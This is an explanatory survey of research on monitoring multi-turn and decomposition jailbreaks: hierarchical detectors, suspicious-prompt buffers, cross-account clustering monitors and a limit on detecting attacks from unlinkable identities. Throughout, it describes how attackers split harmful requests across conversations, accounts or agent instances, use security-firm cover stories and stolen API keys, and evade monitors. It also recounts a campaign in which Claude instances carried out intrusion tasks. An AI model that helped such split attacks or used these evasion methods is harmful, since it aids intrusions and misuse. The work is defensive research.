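A hierarchical detector keeps both sides of the conversation without processing it as one long text. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the security company Zscaler. A small language model first turns each message into a separate summary, a list of 768 numbers. A second network then reads the summaries in order, with a label for who wrote each message. It can also use the stored representations of individual words when a summary isn't detailed enough.

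The saving comes from the way such models compare words. In a standard language model, the main cost of a long text comes from comparing every token with every other. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, that means

$$(24 \times 256)^2 \approx 37.7 \text{ million}$$

comparisons per layer. Reading the messages separately takes $24 \times 256^2$, or about 1.6 million, which is 24 times fewer. The second network adds little, because it works mainly with 24 summaries. In a live conversation, a provider could also store the results for old messages and process only the new one at each turn, although Hu and colleagues tested the detector on recorded conversations.

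The test set had 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were attacks.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.939 |
| Same message reader, summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.830 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.869 |

The second row isolates the benefit of relating messages to each other. Averaging the summaries discards their order and dilutes a few suspicious messages among many ordinary ones. Relating the messages instead raised recall by 16.5 percentage points and reduced false alarms. The comparison with Claude is less informative, because the detector had trained on nearly 99,000 labelled conversations and Claude is a general-purpose model.

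Hu and colleagues removed conversations that matched between the training and test sets, but both sets still drew most of their harmless chats from the same public collections and included similar synthetic attacks. Accuracy on a new service could therefore be lower. If 100 in every million conversations were harmful, the detector would raise about 300 flags for every correct one even if it performed as well as published, so it would fit better as the first stage of a cascade than as an automatic block.

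The detector's efficiency depends on reading only the first 256 tokens of each message and only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 turns. In the running example, it would miss more than a third of each 400-token reply and everything from the first eight of the 20 turns. If an attack begins early and then pauses for a long stretch of ordinary conversation, its opening steps could fall outside the latest 24 messages by the time it resumes. A provider could raise both limits at extra cost, but would need to retrain the detector.

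The test also provides little evidence about decomposition, because only 94 of the 5,856 attacks came from a collection designed to break a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Most of the others relied on role-play, manipulation or gradual escalation, which tend to leave clues in the wording of individual messages. Without such clues, the detector has to infer the goal from how the requests fit together, which may be harder for a small model working from summaries than for a large one that reads the full text.

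## What if the attack is spread over several conversations or accounts?

Suppose the twelve-message attack from the earlier example is split into two conversations of six messages each. A monitor that read all twelve together put the probability of harm at about 98%. If it reads the two conversations separately, it puts the probability at about 7% for each. If the attack is split into four conversations of three messages, the probability falls to about 0.3% for each. These probabilities are correct given what each conversation contains, so a better model wouldn't raise them.

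Starting a new conversation is a disadvantage for the attacker too, because the model also loses the earlier turns. Crescendo builds on the model's own replies, and a new conversation has none. A decomposition attack avoids this problem if each request makes sense alone and the attacker keeps the answers.

### A real campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

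The operators' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the attack's progress and combined results from many sessions, so it didn't have to give any instance the whole plan. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic eventually detected the operation through its sustained activity, which peaked at several requests per second, a rate no human could match. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. It hasn't disclosed how the operators divided the work among those accounts. The case shows that a provider can trace a split attack back to its accounts, but some intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic did so. An attacker who needs only a few answers would attract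 much less attention.

### How much does splitting a request help the attacker?

Splitting a request across conversations is worthwhile only if the guarded model can provide information the attacker can't get elsewhere. Many safety tests can't measure this advantage because weak models without safeguards already answer their questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a collection of questions that strong models refuse and weak models get wrong.

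They asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite multiple-choice questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge into harder and more harmful ones. They kept a question only if several strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed all three filters, leaving 50 biology questions. Because the answer key relies on agreement between models, it could contain mistakes those models share.

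In the decomposition attack, the weaker model was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. It split each question and combined the replies. The table shows the misuse rate, which is the share of questions the attacker answers correctly. For the last column, the researchers trained the small model to split questions better, using only harmless examples.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Decomposition | Decomposition after training |
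|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had the largest advantage on the models that refused most. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most of the questions when asked directly, and Crescendo worked better on it than decomposition. Splitting a question the model would have answered anyway made the results worse, so the benefit of decomposition comes from avoiding refusals.

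The GPT-5 figures need a baseline. With four options per question, guessing would score about 25%. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so an attacker who used Crescendo on GPT-5 would have done better by guessing. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measure the benefit to the attacker as "misuse uplift", the difference between the attack's success rate and the weak model's own on a set of tasks $T$:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

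If the weak model scores about 25%, decomposition on GPT-5 gives an uplift of about 20 percentage points, much less than the 44-point jump from 1.3% to 45.3%.

The uplift also depends on what the attacker already has. Qwen3 235B, a much larger open model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help. Another open model, Qwen2.5 72B, rose from 68% to 78%. Once open models can do a task, an attacker has little reason to split it into requests for a guarded model. The risk is therefore greatest for tasks that only the newest guarded models can do.

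GPT-5 answered only 48% of the sub-questions, which means many of them didn't look harmless enough to get an answer. A provider that counted refusals for each account would have had some evidence of these attacks, even without understanding how the questions fitted together.

### Keeping each user's most suspicious prompts

Llama Guard 3, a guard model that read one prompt at a time, had little success detecting the pieces of decomposed questions, with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. The test was hard because the harmless prompts were also pieces of questions about hazardous subjects, but ones that leading models answer without objection. Training the guard model on a fifth of the prompts raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89.

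A provider can instead judge the user by collecting prompts from all the conversations on one account. The simplest way is to reread the user's latest prompts whenever a new one arrives. An attacker can defeat this by sending so many harmless prompts that the monitor no longer rereads the harmful ones.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues designed a buffer that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. The trained guard model scores how suspicious each prompt is. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the buffer, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the prompts together suggest misuse. If they do, the provider blocks the user's later requests.

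The AUC rose from 0.71 on single prompts to 0.86 with the buffer when Llama 3 70B was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained guard model was. The larger model was probably better at working out how the prompts related to each other, while the guard model had been trained on single prompts.

Harmless traffic still makes the buffer less accurate. The researchers simulated users who had sent between 10 and 400 prompts, and found that mixing harmful prompts with more harmless ones could significantly increase false alarms for every classifier they tried. At thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful cases, more than 80% of the buffer's flags were wrong.

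The guard model that fills the buffer has an AUC of 0.76, which helps explain why. On average, 24% of harmless prompts score above a randomly chosen harmful one. If a user sends 400 harmless prompts, about 96 will outrank an average harmful prompt, which then won't be among the top 30. The attacker's most suspicious prompts may still get into the buffer, but the attacker has an incentive to avoid writing any that stand out. The harmless prompts would have to be on subjects similar to the harmful ones to work this well, since questions about cooking would score lower.

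The buffer is fairly cheap to read. If each user message has 100 tokens, as in the earlier example, a full buffer holds 3,000 tokens. Reading it at each of 20 turns would cost about $6,000 per million conversations at Claude Haiku 5.5's ordinary price, compared with $10,500 for rereading the whole conversation without caching. A larger judge would cost more. The provider also has to store these prompts and link them to an account for as long as it wants to keep them in the buffer.

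### Finding related requests from different accounts

A user-level buffer starts empty for every new account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses difficult exercises from a hacking benchmark to study attackers who spread the work over many accounts. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, had the full goal and gave GPT-5.2 agents narrow tasks, which it described as ordinary engineering. Each agent had its own history.

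gpt-oss-120b solved none of these exercises alone but 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A monitor based on GPT-4.1 mini read each agent's transcript separately. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly all decomposition attacks that stayed in one conversation, but only 20% of the distributed ones.

The researchers then built a monitor that groups similar requests from all accounts. It first scores each request in its own conversation, as an ordinary monitor would. It then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one. The monitor keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster.

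The monitor calls a language model if the new request looks fairly suspicious or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold. The model checks whether the new request and the cluster's most suspicious entries belong to one attack. Several mild signals from different accounts can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to an ordinary monitor's, because the monitor compares each request with a limited number of clusters and rarely calls the language model.

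The researchers hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
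| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Clustering helped only modestly in both settings, and even at 100 to one, attacks were far more common than they are on most services. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, the monitor would refuse something in about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. The harmless traffic was mostly ordinary coding and web browsing, so hacking exercises may have been easier to distinguish from it than on a service with many security professionals.

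Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also had six people who fully understood how the monitor worked attack it for two months. The attackers found that changing names and vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the researchers had the monitor search a set of related clusters instead of one.

Unexpectedly, the monitor in this exercise also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated, because people reused variations of the same attack even after switching accounts. For these jailbreaks, evidence from other sessions helped more than a longer history within one conversation, where the flag rate stopped rising after a few thousand tokens.

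### Ordinary users coordinate too

Groups of legitimate users can look like a coordinated attack. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send near-identical requests from several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies how much this resemblance limits detection when many accounts work together to copy a model by collecting its answers. That attack differs from decomposition, but the provider also has to link accounts by what they ask.

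Detectors can catch a campaign only if its accounts look more unusual as a group than any set of ordinary users active that week. In tests on real chat logs, Khilar added 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week. When the added accounts drew their questions from a standard mathematics dataset, the main detectors caught the campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined accounts separately caught almost nothing.

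Those 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When the share fell to 2.5% or less, no detector both caught the campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. The detectors also flagged legitimate work as an attack. In one set of tests, a harmless team running a mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts triggered an alarm in about 80% of weeks.

A decomposition attack would probably be harder to find this way. A copying campaign needs thousands of answers, while the harmful tasks in DecompBench took about six requests each. Six requests are unlikely to stand out in a week of ordinary traffic unless their content is unusual.

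Khilar cites two large copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in September 2026. One sent more than 151 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts in three months, and Anthropic linked the accounts by the fixed prompt they all used. The other forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. If forwarded requests follow the same patterns as other users' requests, no monitor can separate them by content alone.

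### A limit when the provider can't link requests

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a provider can do if it understands every request perfectly but can't tell who will combine the answers. The proof assumes that the provider refuses the task when asked for all of it, that the attacker can't do the task without the provider, and that other users ask for each piece for harmless reasons.

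Suppose a provider wants to stop two harmful tasks. The first needs three pieces, which 10, 20 and 40 harmless requests also ask for, respectively. The second needs two pieces, which 15 and 30 harmless requests also ask for. Blocking one necessary piece stops a task, so for each task the provider should block the piece that the fewest harmless requests ask for. This means refusing 10 + 15 = 25 harmless requests.

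If the provider can afford to refuse only five on average, its best policy is to block both pieces at random in one attack campaign out of five. The attacker then succeeds in the other four. In general, the lowest success rate the provider can guarantee across all the tasks is

$$\text{ASR}^*(B) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the average number of matching harmless requests the provider refuses in one campaign. $D$ is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task, which is the total number of harmless requests for the least-requested piece of each task. In the example, $B$ is 5 and $D$ is 25, so the success rate is 80%.

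The formula assumes that the attacker fixes a plan in advance and tries each piece once, that there is no other way to complete the task, and that each harmless request matches a piece of only one task. Most importantly, it assumes that nothing the provider can see makes the attacker's request more suspicious than harmless requests for the same piece. It also assumes that the provider knows which piece of each task is least disruptive to block, and has the complete history of all requests and unlimited computation. A less well-informed monitor therefore can't beat the limit under the same assumptions.

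Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 programming tasks with harmful aims. The tasks needed 365 pieces in total, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. $D$ was 1,998. If the provider refuses 1% of the harmless requests, or about 114, the attacker's success rate on the least protected task is still

$$1 - \frac{114}{1{,}998} \approx 94\%$$

Reducing it to zero would mean refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests. The harmless requests counted here are only those that match a piece of a harmful task, so the refused share of all the service's traffic could be much smaller.

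The limit is less severe if few people have a harmless reason to ask for one of the pieces. $D$ is then small, and the provider can block that piece while refusing few legitimate users. A provider that studies a dangerous task in advance should therefore look for the necessary step with the fewest legitimate uses, even if other steps look more alarming.

Attacks are also easier to stop when the provider can recognise its regular customers. In the best case Sun and colleagues considered, harmless requests for a piece kept coming from the same familiar group, while the attacker's came from new identities. A provider could then stop every attack by blocking the newcomers, refusing only 0.8% of the harmless requests. But if the attacker can retry, its success rate in this case, with a 1% limit on refusals, rises to 37% with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen.

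### How did actual monitors compare?

The researchers tested ten policies, including one with no defence. They allowed each to refuse at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On the main test tasks, attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time against the best practical monitor within both limits, which judged each request together with a summary of related earlier ones. On types of task new to the monitors, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time against every policy within the limits.

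Some of this failure may be due to weak models. To keep the comparison affordable, Sun and colleagues gave all the monitors that relied on a language-model judge the same 2-billion-parameter model. Their adaptation of the clustering monitor blocked nothing at its chosen threshold, but the original used the stronger GPT-4.1 mini, so this result is weak evidence of how well the original would have done.

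A better judge couldn't have solved the whole problem, though. One policy received a correct label showing which piece each request asked for. When it kept a single record for all users, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the matching harmless requests, because it combined pieces requested by unrelated people. When it kept a separate record for each identity, it stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new identity for every request. A reference policy that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without refusing any harmless requests.

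These results are consistent with the clustering monitor's success in its own tests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid attacks in mostly unrelated traffic, where a cluster of suspicious requests was good evidence of an attack. Sun and colleagues surrounded each attack request with harmless requests for the same thing, so similarity was no longer evidence of an attack. Real traffic probably falls between these cases and varies by subject. The harmful tasks were also synthetic, and language models wrote the matching requests, so the 94% figure isn't an estimate for any real service.

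### Identity, the price of an account and control over answers

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs information that the requests themselves don't contain, or some control over what users can combine. Reliable identity checks would provide such information. If each person could have only one account, the provider could keep one record per person, and an attacker couldn't start again by opening another account.

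Even partial links are useful. When Khilar gave a detector 30% of the accounts in a copying campaign, the detector found 96% to 100% of all the accounts involved. The test was easier than real use because the detector knew the campaign's size and used thresholds chosen with hindsight. The result still suggests that combining payment or network records with the content of requests works better than using either alone.

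Charging for new accounts would discourage some attacks much more than others. Suppose an account costs $20 to open. The 5,380 accounts that forwarded customers' requests would have cost about $108,000, while a decomposition attack with six requests, each from a new account, would cost $120. Someone planning a valuable theft could still find that worth paying. As in the inspection games discussed earlier, the price has to be large compared with what the attacker hopes to gain if it is to deter them.

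Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that banks already have to verify their customers, and suggest that AI providers could build on those checks. An attacker who opens many accounts also has to find new payment methods or pass verification repeatedly, and switching between accounts may look unusual.

Stolen accounts get around many of these measures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to access a model. The activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. The report also describes criminals who used automated tools to get past identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. A provider therefore can't treat a verified account as proof of who is using it. Blocking a stolen account could also cut off its owner.

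Identity checks also exclude legitimate users who lack the right documents or a bank card, and deter those who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A user-level record can be especially sensitive because it keeps the prompts that looked most suspicious, such as the questions about overdoses from the nurse in the earlier example. Monitoring across accounts goes further by comparing one person's requests with everyone else's. Khilar warns that pooling users' queries in this way can create new routes for private information to leak.

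Privacy-preserving credentials, one of the possible remedies Sun and colleagues list, could reduce this conflict. In principle, such a credential could show that two requests came from the same verified person without revealing who that person is. The provider could still connect everything the person asked, and someone could still use a stolen credential.

Providers can also limit what users do with answers. They can reserve sensitive capabilities for approved customers, restrict an agent's tools, or run the agent in an isolated environment where they can see the results. These limits suit agents, because the harm an agent does often depends on actions that the provider can observe or prevent. The limits also slow legitimate work that needs the restricted tools, such as security testing. The provider has much less control when the attacker wants only information, because it can't take back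 an answer once the user has copied it.
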